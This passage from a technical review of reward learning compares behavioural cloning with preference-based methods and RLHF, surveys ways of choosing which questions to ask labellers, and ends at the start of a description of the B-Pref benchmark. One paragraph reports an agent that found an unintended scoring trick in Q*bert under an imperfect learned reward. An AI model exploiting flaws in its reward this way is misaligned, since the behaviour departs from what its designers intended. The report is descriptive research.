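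| Game | Best demonstration | BCO | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd workers' ranking | Accuracy of crowd workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |

T-REX beat both the best demonstration and BCO in seven of the eight games when it was given the true ranking. With the crowd workers' ranking, it beat the best demonstration in five. Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs, which favours methods whose results vary widely between runs.

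T-REX sometimes scored highly even though its learned reward was inaccurate. Its reward model for Q\*bert poorly predicted the true scores of better runs, yet the policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. None of the demonstrations contained this behaviour. On simulated robots, T-REX did best where its predicted returns tracked the true ones. A HalfCheetah trained on the worst set of demonstrations travelled 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration and 7.7 for BCO. For Ant with a better set of demonstrations, the predicted returns tracked the true ones weakly, and T-REX travelled 7.3 units, compared with 26.6 for BCO and 54.6 for the best demonstration.

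Ordinary cloning can't use the ranking directly, but the ranking can be used to select the better runs for cloning. Brown and colleagues tried this on Atari and found no fraction that worked better than using all 12 runs, probably because so few remained. Their comparison of T-REX with cloning supports learning from rankings when good demonstrations are unavailable, but it doesn't show how the two methods compare when good demonstrations are available.

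Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, pretrained a policy on expert demonstrations, then improved it with a reward model fitted to comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. The baseline used imitation alone. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, and reduced schedules used a half, a quarter and a sixth of that number. Each experiment had three runs of 50 million agent steps. A program with access to the game score gave most of the labels, but contractors labelled some runs.

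The abstract reports that the combined method beat imitation in seven of nine games, but the main text reports that it did so in every game except Private Eye. In six games, it beat imitation with every label schedule. In Private Eye, preference feedback made the policy much worse unless the reward model was also trained on the demonstrations.

Behavioural cloning can complement learning from preferences by supplying starting behaviour that makes people's comparisons informative. In these experiments, preferences alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where an agent that explores at random rarely reaches anything worth comparing. In Q\*bert, demonstrations with about 1,100 preference labels outperformed the full 6,800 labels without demonstrations. Across the games, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. However,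 demonstrations made the result worse in Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly.

Brown and colleagues contrast the 66 pairs in a ranking of 12 runs with 3,400 labels for the Ibarz method, but this 50-fold difference overstates the saving in effort. A person ranking whole games watches much more play per comparison than one judging short clips. The test with crowd workers also collected six answers per pair, or 396 per game. The two methods also received different demonstrations, and those in the Ibarz experiments scored about 38 times higher on average.

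### Surgical electrocautery

Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, applied T-REX to a robot that cuts tissue with a heated tool. In simulation, the robot had to either touch two spheres in any order or find the point that attached a piece of tissue to the surface below. Its input was a partial cloud of 3D points from the scene, which a pretrained network compressed into 256 numbers. A deliberately poor motion planner generated 900 runs for the sphere task and 1,800 for the tissue task. The researchers used a known reward function, rather than a surgeon's judgement, to label the better run in each pair.

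The experiments compared reward learning with three cloned policies. One copied the preferred run from every compared pair, another copied the top 20% of the runs, and the third copied as many expert runs as the reward learner was given poor runs. These baselines are stronger than those in most papers because they include both cloning from better data and cloning that uses the labels.

Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded in close to 80% of trials on the spheres and 80% on the tissue. Policies trained on the true reward reached 85% and almost 90%, so using the learned reward reduced success only slightly. Karimi and colleagues report improvements over the expert-trained clone of 64.13% and 44.70%. If these are percentage points, the clone succeeded in about 16% and 35% of trials; if they are relative gains, it succeeded in about 49% and 55%. The learned reward did better under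 both readings, but the gap is much larger under the first. Karimi and colleagues do not report the number of independent training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

They also tested how few preferences were enough by repeatedly halving the number of labels, from 13,050 to 407. Reaching 80% success took 6,525 labels on the spheres and 815 on the tissue. Accuracy on held-out comparisons does not explain these thresholds. When the labels were halved again, it fell only from 86.6% to 85.9% on the spheres, and it rose from 76.4% to 79.4% on the tissue. Labels from people would probably contain more mistakes, so the same numbers might not be enough in an operating theatre. If each comparison took five seconds, 6,525 would take about nine hours and 815 a little over one.

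On a physical robot cutting bovine muscle, the method succeeded in five of seven trials (95% interval roughly 36% to 92%). In both failures the robot stopped just short of the target, and the point clouds from the real tissue differed from those in the simulated training data. The experiments did not test behavioural cloning on the physical robot, so the method's measured advantage over it comes entirely from simulation.

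### Corrections and pretrained robot policies

Recent robotics work often starts with imitation and then adds human corrections or reinforcement learning. *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes such a system. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a large network that takes in camera images and instructions and outputs robot movements. The company began with demonstrations, let the robot attempt tasks on its own, and had operators take over to correct mistakes. People also labelled attempts as successes or failures. The company used these labels to train a value function, which estimates how close an attempt is to success, and the policy then learned to favour actions that improved the estimate.

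The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. This is the most practically relevant result here because the method improved a strong imitation policy on physical tasks. But the improved policy also had additional robot experience, corrections and outcome labels, so its gain over the original policy can't be attributed to the learned value function alone. A closer comparison would train a behavioural cloning policy on the same corrections and successful attempts.

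Corrections can be less precise than a demonstrated action. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses relative feedback such as "more to the left". A network learns from these cues how to adjust an action, then guides the agent's exploration in place of the person. The agent still receives the environment's reward, so this is not reward learning, but the experiment compares how useful different kinds of labels are.

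In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrective cues reduced the training needed by about a third, and good-or-bad ratings took five times as many labels to give the same benefit. Guidance from cues did as well as guidance from demonstrations or slightly better. When a simulated walking robot had to navigate to a goal, 350 to 500 cues were enough, but demonstrations needed only 50 to 100 labels. Schiavi and colleagues attribute the success of demonstrations there to how easy it is to copy the strategy of walking roughly towards the goal. The value of a demonstration relative to a cue therefore differed between the two tasks. Each result averages five training runs with simulated feedback.

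### Language models

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared supervised fine-tuning, the language-model version of cloning, with RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned models on summaries by the people who wrote the posts, fitted a reward model to about 65,000 human comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model on that reward model's scores. People preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the original writers' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large.

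A perfect copy of the writers would be expected to win half of these comparisons, so the supervised model was already near the limit of copying. RLHF passed that limit because the labellers' comparisons used to train it contained information about quality that the example summaries lacked. Collecting this training data took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that this had kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for the supervised baseline. Their result therefore shows that RLHF beat imitation of freely available summaries, but not whether it would beat imitation of better summaries written by the same labellers.

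In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared how well supervised fine-tuning and RLHF generalise to unfamiliar inputs in summarisation and instruction following. They tested the summarisers on news articles as well as Reddit posts. RLHF generalised better, especially when the test inputs differed more from the training inputs. It also made the outputs considerably less varied, which matters if a user wants several different answers to choose from. As in the earlier summarisation study, the RLHF model had received preference information that the fine-tuned model had not, so the experiment compares two training procedures as people use them rather than two ways of using the same labels.

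The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) has become a common shorthand for this kind of finding, but the experiment didn't involve rewards learned from people. The tasks were an arithmetic card game and street navigation, where a program could check each answer. The researchers trained a model under one set of rules and tested it under another. In the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

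On the text version of the card game under the changed rules, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. On text navigation with a changed set of directions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while further fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. The reinforcement learning runs started from a fine-tuned model because the model needed fine-tuning to produce answers in a usable format.

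*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the general conclusion. Based on experiments with a similar card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it attributes much of the failure to fine-tuning on one fixed set of instructions. Varying the instructions during training let the fine-tuned models follow new ones, and adding worked reasoning to the examples helped them with harder problems. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or exceeded the reinforcement learning baselines. Neither study's results apply directly to RLHF, because a program that checks arithmetic does not make the errors that a reward model fitted to human preferences makes.

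### What each side received

The table lists the inputs for six of the comparisons. "Human minutes" is the time people spent giving feedback in each experiment. The Atari times are estimates based on the three to five seconds per label that Christiano and colleagues measured.

| Study | Demonstrations | Labels | Environment steps | Dynamics model | Human minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon | Same runs for both | None | Cloning: 0; GAIL: 1.5 to 75 million | None | 0; trained policies gave the demonstrations |
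| Fu and colleagues | Expert runs for both | None | GAIL: original environment only; AIRL: original and altered | None | 0; trained policies gave the demonstrations |
| Brown and colleagues, Atari | Same 12 runs for BCO and T-REX | BCO: none; T-REX: ranking of the 12 runs | BCO: 20,000 random steps; T-REX: 50 million frames | BCO: a model that infers actions; T-REX: none | 0 with the true ranking |
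| Ibarz and colleagues | Same runs for both | Imitation: 0; combined method: about 1,100 to 6,800 | Imitation: 0; combined method: 50 million | None | Demonstrations, plus about 340 to 570 if people gave all 6,800 labels |
| Karimi and colleagues | Cloning: selected or expert runs; reward learner: all the poor runs | One clone used preferences to select runs; reward learner: 14,000 sampled pairs | Cloning: 0; reward learner: practice with 450 simulated robots in parallel | None | 0; a known reward gave the preferences |
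| Stiennon and colleagues | Same example summaries | Fine-tuning: 0; RLHF: about 65,000 | Fine-tuning: 0; RLHF: sampled summaries | Known exactly | Thousands of hours for the comparisons |

In the GAIL and AIRL experiments, both methods had the same information about what the expert wanted but different amounts of practice. Cloning had no practice in the GAIL experiment, and only AIRL could retrain in the altered environments in the AIRL experiment. In the Atari preference experiments and the summarisation study, the reward learner had more information and more practice than cloning. None of these six comparisons gave people the same fixed number of hours to produce each kind of feedback.

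A comparison can be useful even when the methods receive unequal inputs. A hospital with a good simulator and no expert demonstrations can reasonably use it to choose the method that relies on the simulator. But the result would not help a hospital with skilled demonstrators and no simulator. To support a claim that reward learning needs less human feedback, the comparison must also give both methods equal human feedback.

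### How to make a cloning baseline fair

The most important condition is that both methods receive equal human time. At four seconds each, 6,800 comparisons take about 7.6 hours. If the reward learner receives those labels on top of an initial set of demonstrations, the cloning baseline should receive another 7.6 hours of demonstrations. Both totals should include time spent setting up equipment, discarding failed attempts and checking answers. If people can't demonstrate the task well, the extra hours may improve the clone very little. That would be a legitimate advantage for reward learning, but the experiment has to measure it.

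If labels already exist, a second cloning baseline should use them. It can copy only the preferred runs, as one of the surgical baselines did, or give better runs more weight. This separates the benefit of the preference information from the benefit of fitting a reward model to it.

The baseline also needs careful tuning. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, cloning trained on 70% of its data and used the other 30% to decide when to stop. With four runs of 50 steps, that leaves about 140 state-action pairs for training, while GAIL used all 200. It would be better to choose the settings on a split like this and then retrain on all the data. The loss also needs careful choice, and the logarithmic loss is a sensible default. The architecture should be large enough to represent the demonstrator's behaviour and should receive the same history of observations. If researchers tune the reward learner using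 its true score in the simulator, they should tune the clone the same way, with the same number of trials.

Both methods should start from the same pretrained model. In the surgical study, the network that compresses point clouds had learned from 71,000 arrangements of spheres and 10,000 of tissue before reward learning began. A cloned policy that had to learn to interpret raw point clouds from demonstrations alone would be at a disadvantage unrelated to rewards. For language models, the supervised baseline should also get the same prompts and varied instructions as the reward-learning method.

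Practice in the environment is harder to equalise, because plain cloning doesn't use it. Researchers can report the number of practice steps separately and add a control that practises without the learned reward. Brown and colleagues ran a simple version of this control on their simulated robots, whose training reward also included a standard penalty for using large forces. Training on the penalty alone didn't make the robots move forwards, so the learned reward was necessary. In a changed environment, a clone that receives DAgger corrections there is a useful additional baseline if an expert is available. The time spent on corrections should count towards the human time.

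Finally, each method should have the same number of independent training runs, with the average and spread reported for each method. Fifty test runs of one trained policy show how consistently that policy behaves, but not whether another training run would produce one as good. The Walker scores fell from 0.89 to 0.24 as the clone's data more than doubled, and repeated training would have shown how much of that drop was due to chance.

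## Choosing which questions to ask

The designer of an active learner decides where candidate questions come from, how to rank them, how many to ask before refitting the reward model, and when to stop. Most research is about ranking, but the learner can only choose from the candidates it is given.

### Pools and constructed questions

Most learners choose from a pool of recorded clips. A thousand clips form 499,500 possible pairs, and scoring them all is slow. The pool is also limited to recorded behaviour, so it may not include a clip of the robot in the trap.

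The alternative is to construct the question that scores best. Reddy and colleagues do this with whole hypothetical trajectories. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates the ideal pair of options directly, without scoring a list of candidates. If the person can only judge items from a fixed dataset, the method then searches the dataset for the pair closest to the ideal one. Replacing each option separately with its nearest neighbour can fail, because the two neighbours may differ in some unimportant respect. The method therefore measures how far each pair as a whole departs from the ideal, and calculates the exact score only for the best matches. For one randomly chosen user in a dataset of Reddit summaries, it predicted preferences about as well as scoring the whole pool and took much less time per question.

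Simulated rollouts also widen the choice of questions. Sim-OPRL, which Pace and colleagues introduced in 2024, is for agents that have a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot interact with the environment. It fits a dynamics model to those runs and asks people to compare trajectories simulated in the model. It favours trajectories that might be very good, but penalises those that stray from the recorded data, where the simulation may be wrong.

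### What the ranking rewards

Suppose a learner has two equally likely hypotheses about the robot's task. Under one, the far corner is a goal; under the other, it is a trap. For any pair of clips, each hypothesis gives a probability that the person prefers the first clip. Call these probabilities p₁ and p₂, or p₁ to p_M if there are M hypotheses, and let p̄ be their average. The entropy of an answer with probability p, in bits, is

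$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 when p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. Four common acquisition functions are then:

$$\text{predictive entropy}=H(\bar p)\qquad\qquad \text{disagreement}=\frac1M\sum_{i}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

$$\text{volume removal}=\min(\bar p,\,1-\bar p)\qquad \text{mutual information}=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{i}H(p_i)$$

The table gives their scores for five possible questions.

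| Predictions of the two hypotheses | Predictive entropy (bits) | Volume removal | Disagreement | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

In the top row, the average prediction is 0.5, so the learner has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Of this, H(0.9) = 0.47 bits would remain even if the learner knew which hypothesis was true, because the person mistakenly gives the less likely answer one time in ten. The answer therefore provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the reward, and raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9.

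In the second row, both hypotheses give each answer a probability of 0.5, perhaps because the two clips are identical. The answer gives no information about the reward, but its predictive entropy is still 1 bit. A learner that ranks questions by predictive entropy could use all its queries on questions like this.

Volume removal, introduced by Sadigh and colleagues in 2017, has the same flaw. It treats the possible reward functions as a region of space and chooses the question that would remove the most volume whichever answer the person gives. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score for a pair depends only on p̄, so volume removal ranks pairs in the same order as predictive entropy and gives two indistinguishable clips the maximum score of 0.5. Bıyık and colleagues identified this problem in 2019 and proposed mutual information instead. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement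 Learning* tested volume removal on comparison queries and found that the method often got stuck.

Disagreement avoids questions that the person would answer almost at random, and it takes little compute to calculate from an ensemble, a handful of reward networks trained from different starting weights. Christiano and colleagues used it, and it remains common with neural networks. But it scores the last two rows of the table equally, although an answer to the question with predictions of 0.99 and 0.69 provides more than twice as much information as an answer to the other. The hypothesis that predicts 0.99 gives the person only a 1% chance of picking the second clip, so it becomes very unlikely if they pick that clip.

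### The quality of the uncertainty estimate

These scores help only if the hypotheses cover the plausible rewards. If all the networks in an ensemble extrapolate from the area around (0, 0) in the same way, their predictions for the far corner will match, and the learner will not query it.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduced PreferenceEKF, a method for maintaining a wider set of hypotheses with little computation. It briefly trains a network on a few labels, finds 200 main directions in which the weights moved, and keeps a Gaussian distribution over positions along those directions. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates this distribution after each answer. The learner can then draw 100 networks from the distribution to estimate the mutual information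 of each question.

They compared it with four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control datasets, with 60 labels after a warm-up of eight. Simulated answers were wrong about 5% to 15% of the time. The score was the area under the curve of how well each reward model predicted held-out comparisons. The results separate two possible sources of improvement:

| Comparison | Difference in score | p-value |
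|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF: chosen against random questions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five: chosen against random questions | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout: chosen against random questions | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| PreferenceEKF against the ensemble, both with chosen questions | 0.05 | below 0.001 |

Choosing questions helped the ensemble considerably but made no clear difference to PreferenceEKF. The differences in score imply that PreferenceEKF with random questions scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones, so most of PreferenceEKF's advantage came from learning more from each label. Dropout, which gets different predictions by switching off random parts of one network, did no better with chosen questions than with random ones.

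PreferenceEKF also took only about 12 minutes a run, roughly a fifth of the ensemble's time. But when Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the active methods gave similar policies, so better predictions of comparisons did not produce better behaviour. With labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences in preferences among the workers.

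### Questions that decide between policies

Mutual information about the reward counts every uncertainty equally, whether or not it affects what the agent should do. *Information Directed Reward Learning* (IDRL) instead selects questions that help decide between promising policies.

It finds those policies by Thompson sampling. The learner draws a reward function at random from its current distribution, trains a policy that is nearly optimal for it, and repeats this to build a set of candidates. Let Ĝ(π) be the uncertain return of policy π, given the data D collected so far. The learner picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain:

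$$\pi_1,\pi_2=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'}H\big(\hat G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi')\mid D\big)$$

It then asks the question q whose answer y provides the most information about that difference:

$$q^*=\arg\max_q I\big(\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2);\,(q,y)\mid D\big)$$

In the example of the robot that collects food, both plausible routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the values of the cherry and pear don't affect the difference in return between the routes. The learner needs ratings for only the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

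In a larger test, a simulated swimmer or four-legged "ant" had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table shows the regret after 20 simulated ratings of clips.

| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

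Seeking information about the whole reward did no better than asking at random, because the learner spread its questions along the entire corridor. IDRL first asked about clips near the robot's starting point, then about clips farther along as the policy improved. Its policies were much better even though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

With frequent updates to the candidates, a run took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the baselines. Updating them only once halved the time for the swimmer and cut it to about 10 hours for the ant.

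The gain was less consistent on eight standard control tasks with neural-network reward models and 1,400 comparisons. IDRL did best on average, with a clear gain on Hopper, but it performed about the same as the baselines on Walker2d and worse than asking random questions on HalfCheetah. Each task had only five training runs. In a driving simulator, IDRL had only a small advantage over plain mutual information.

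### Query–policy misalignment

Training a set of candidate policies takes a lot of computation, but a simpler rule also directs questions towards feedback that helps the policy improve. Earlier work, including that of Ibarz and colleagues, observed that elaborate methods of choosing questions often barely outperform random choice. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to query–policy misalignment, meaning that the chosen clips often show behaviour the current policy no longer produces. Labels on those clips may make the reward model more accurate overall without helping the current policy improve.

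In one illustrative experiment, an agent learned to cross a square to reach a goal, using only eight labels. Random selection and disagreement-based selection both often picked clips from places the policy no longer visited. Choosing only recent clips gave better learning curves.

A simple bound supports the idea. Suppose that, over the states and actions the current policy visits, the average reward error is at most ε and the error in estimating long-run returns from that learned reward is at most α. The total error in the estimated returns is then at most

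$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 contributes up to 1 to this total. Errors elsewhere do not appear in the bound, but it gives no guarantee about better behaviour that the policy has not yet tried.

The proposed remedy, QPA, draws questions at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten, and uses one reward network instead of an ensemble. QPA also makes two changes unrelated to choosing questions: it takes half of the policy's training data from recent experience, and it extracts many shorter pairs from each labelled pair to train the reward model.

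The table compares QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, two methods that choose questions by disagreement. The last column gives scores for a policy trained on the true reward. All scores are averages over five training runs with a scripted oracle. They are returns, except in the last row, which gives success rates.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
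| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, walk | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Open a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three methods in all 15 combinations of task and label budget that Hu and colleagues tabulated. On the walking task, it scored higher with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150, which suggests that it needs less than half as many labels, but this is uncertain because the gap in scores is only about one standard error. On the door task, the difference between QPA and PEBBLE is small compared with the variation between runs.

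A separate experiment supports the explanation better than the table does. Hu and colleagues added only QPA's method of choosing questions to PEBBLE, and performance improved considerably on all three tasks they tried. Drawing 20% or 50% of QPA's questions from the whole history instead of recent runs made its results worse.

A method can choose questions that are both recent and informative. DUO, which Feng and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, generates questions from the current policy, ranks them by the reward model's uncertainty, and removes near-duplicates by clustering.

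*UBP2* changes where the agent goes as well as what the person sees. It learns ensembles of models for rewards, dynamics and long-run value, and plans H steps ahead by maximising

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu_r+\lambda_r\sigma_r+\lambda_d\sigma_d\big)+\gamma^H\big(\mu_q+\lambda_q\sigma_q\big)$$

Here μ_r and μ_q are the average predicted reward and long-run value. The three σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, dynamics and value. The λ weights set how much each uncertainty attracts the agent, and the program tunes them during training. The agent therefore seeks out places that look either good or poorly understood. To choose pairs for labelling, the method ranks pairs from its whole history and favours those with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty.

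*UBP2* searches the history for clips that a good policy might return to, whereas QPA's variants sampled old clips at random. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with QPA's restriction to recent runs. On simulated manipulation tasks with an oracle, *UBP2* succeeded earlier than its baselines in most cases. Planning also changed the agent's exploration, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the choice of questions.

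### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations to give the agent starting behaviour worth comparing. Bıyık and colleagues' *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2022) uses them to narrow down the reward directly. If the reward is a weighted sum of trajectory features Φ with weights w, a demonstration ξ changes the initial distribution p(w) to

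$$p(w\mid\xi)\propto p(w)\,\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\Phi(\xi)\big)$$

The learner starts with demonstrations because it cannot control what they reveal, but it can choose later comparisons to fill the gaps. It chooses these comparisons by their mutual information with what is still uncertain about the reward function.

If a demonstration shifts the probabilities of the two hypotheses about the far corner from 50:50 to 80:20, the question with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 provides 0.36 bits instead of 0.53. The demonstration has already supplied part of the answer. A question about something the demonstration didn't reveal, such as how much the person minds delay, may now be more informative. The calculation depends on β. If the learner assumes that a clumsy demonstrator is skilled, it may treat an accidental detour as a preference and stop asking about it.

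### Changing the environment in the question

IDRL and QPA aim to find a good policy in one environment. *Information Directed Reward Learning* acknowledges that this may not give the reward model that generalises best. Learning a reward for several environments may require asking about features that have no effect in the current one. In the earlier locked-door example, the person has to see the door open.

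Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, let the learner redesign the environment for each question. They also assume a reward with feature weights w. The learner samples many possible weights, keeps a varied subset, and calculates the best trajectory for each one. It scores every pair of these trajectories by mutual information and keeps the best. An outer search then repeats this in other environments:

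$$\max_{\theta}\ \max_{\xi_A,\xi_B}\ F(\xi_A,\xi_B;\theta)$$

Here θ describes the environment, and F is the information gained by comparing trajectories ξ_A and ξ_B in that environment. For a delivery robot, θ sets the surface of each street. If the shortest route is all asphalt, turning part of it into grass can reveal how much the person dislikes each surface.

In simulation, the researchers measured the correlation between true and learned rewards over a range of feature values. CRED reached 0.998 for a lunar lander, 0.979 for a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for the delivery robot. Removing either the environment design or the sampling of different weights slowed learning or lowered the final correlation.

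They then tested CRED with 25 people from a university campus, who each answered six questions per task with each method. One baseline showed random runs in random environments. The other trained a policy on the current average estimate of the reward and added some exploration. The table shows median results.

| Measure | CRED | Random runs and environments | Average-estimate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
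| Reward correlation, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantages in correlation were statistically significant, except for its advantage over random runs on the table task. The researchers had told participants to prefer behaviour that avoided passing over electronics and behaviour that avoided asphalt roads. The study therefore shows that people could convey an assigned preference in six questions, but it did not test whether the method would recover their own preferences.

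Random runs in random environments were competitive in the simulated delivery task. Many of these runs did not reach the goal, which gave the learner varied features to compare. But the ratings showed that people found such trajectories harder to interpret, a problem the simulation did not capture.

### Pairs that people can judge

Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people are unsure both when options are nearly identical and when they have too little in common to compare. The Bradley–Terry model does not account for the second kind of uncertainty. It predicts more certain answers as the gap in reward grows, so choosing questions by mutual information tends to favour very different options.

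They represent the person's ideal as a point w in the same space as the options. The closer an option is to w, the more the person likes it. The probability of preferring option p to option q is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert w-q\rVert^2-\lVert w-p\rVert^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\lVert w-q\rVert^4+\lVert w-p\rVert^4}}\right)$$

where Φ here is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and σ₀ sets the amount of noise. Suppose the current estimate of the ideal is at 0 on a line, the true ideal is at 1, and σ₀ = 0.5. With a logistic curve for Φ, options at 1 and −1 give the better one a probability of 0.88. Options at 0.1 and −0.1 give it only 0.63, and so do options at 10 and −10. If the noise did not grow with distance, the widest pair would look almost certain to get the right answer.

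The best question under this model places the two options on opposite sides of the current estimate, in the direction of greatest uncertainty and at a moderate distance. In simulations with σ₀ = 0.1, choosing questions this way located the ideal more accurately than an earlier synthesis method, which was at a disadvantage because it assumes a different pattern of noise. The two performed similarly with almost no noise. The new method also did best at tuning a simulated robot's controller. These experiments tested how to choose questions and did not measure how people's reliability changes with distance.

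A wrong model of how people answer does more harm than wasting a question. Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses equally likely, and the probability that a person chooses the first option is 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. If the person can't tell which option is better and guesses, the learner becomes 90% confident in one hypothesis, and half the time it is the wrong one. A "can't tell" option would avoid this.

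### Single questions or batches

Adding up the scores of individual questions can overstate how much the learner gains from asking several at once. Suppose the question with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 appears twice in a batch, as two nearly identical pairs of clips. Each scores 0.53 bits, but together they cannot provide 1.06 bits, because there is only 1 bit to learn about which hypothesis is true. If the person's mistakes on the two are independent, the two questions together provide 0.74 bits, so the second adds 0.21. If the person always gives the same answer to both, the second question adds nothing.

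Asking one question at a time avoids this redundancy but requires an update after every answer. PreferenceEKF needs little computation for each update because it uses only the newest label, while the methods it was compared with retrain on all the labels so far. Larger systems usually ask in batches. Hu and colleagues, for example, asked 10 questions per session on the walking task and 100 on the quadruped tasks.

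The questions in a batch therefore need to vary. The learner can group high-scoring candidates by similarity and take one from each group, or add questions one at a time according to how much new information each provides. Variety alone is not enough, since questions about very different clips can still all have obvious answers.

### When to stop

Most experiments stop after a fixed number of labels, which makes methods easy to compare, but the same number can be more than one task needs and too few for another. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, CRED passed a correlation of 0.95 within four questions for the lunar lander but needed ten for the table task.

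A learner can instead stop when the best remaining question is no longer worth the person's time. If the top score has fallen from 0.53 to 0.05 bits, each answer provides about a tenth as much information for the same effort. However, it is hard to judge how many bits justify a minute of someone's time, and a learner may still have much to find out about features that do not affect its behaviour. IDRL's criterion is easier to interpret because once there is little uncertainty about the differences in return between candidate policies, further answers cannot improve the choice among them by much.

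Stopping queries too early can leave the policy without guidance in states it reaches later. On some quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than a policy trained on the true reward, but its progress stalled after the labels ended. Spreading some of the queries over later training reduces this risk.

Any rule that chooses questions using the learner's own uncertainty fails if the learner underestimates that uncertainty. If all members of an ensemble make the same mistake, their predictions agree, so the rule won't select the questions that would reveal it. A small set of randomly chosen questions, kept out of training, provides an independent check. The actively chosen questions can't provide one because the learner selected them for being unusual.

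## Testing with a simulated oracle

In most of the experiments on choosing questions, a program answered the queries by adding up the true reward of each clip and picking the clip with the higher total. Using people instead would have been slow and expensive. Comparing three methods on the quadruped task, with five training runs per method and 1,000 labels per run, takes 15,000 labels, or about 17 hours of a person's time at four seconds per answer. A method that chooses its own questions also needs new labels every time the researchers change it.

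A program can give the same answer to the same question every time, so no method benefits from being assigned a more careful labeller by luck. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, add that evaluations with only a few people can mislead by chance. If the researchers know the true reward function, they can also calculate the learned policy's true return, which they can't do for a person's unstated wishes. But the results apply to people only as far as the program's answers resemble theirs.

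### The B-Pref benchmark

Early tests often used an oracle that never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced a benchmark with less reliable simulated teachers. It has two locomotion tasks, with a walker and a quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into place. Given two clips, the teacher follows four steps:

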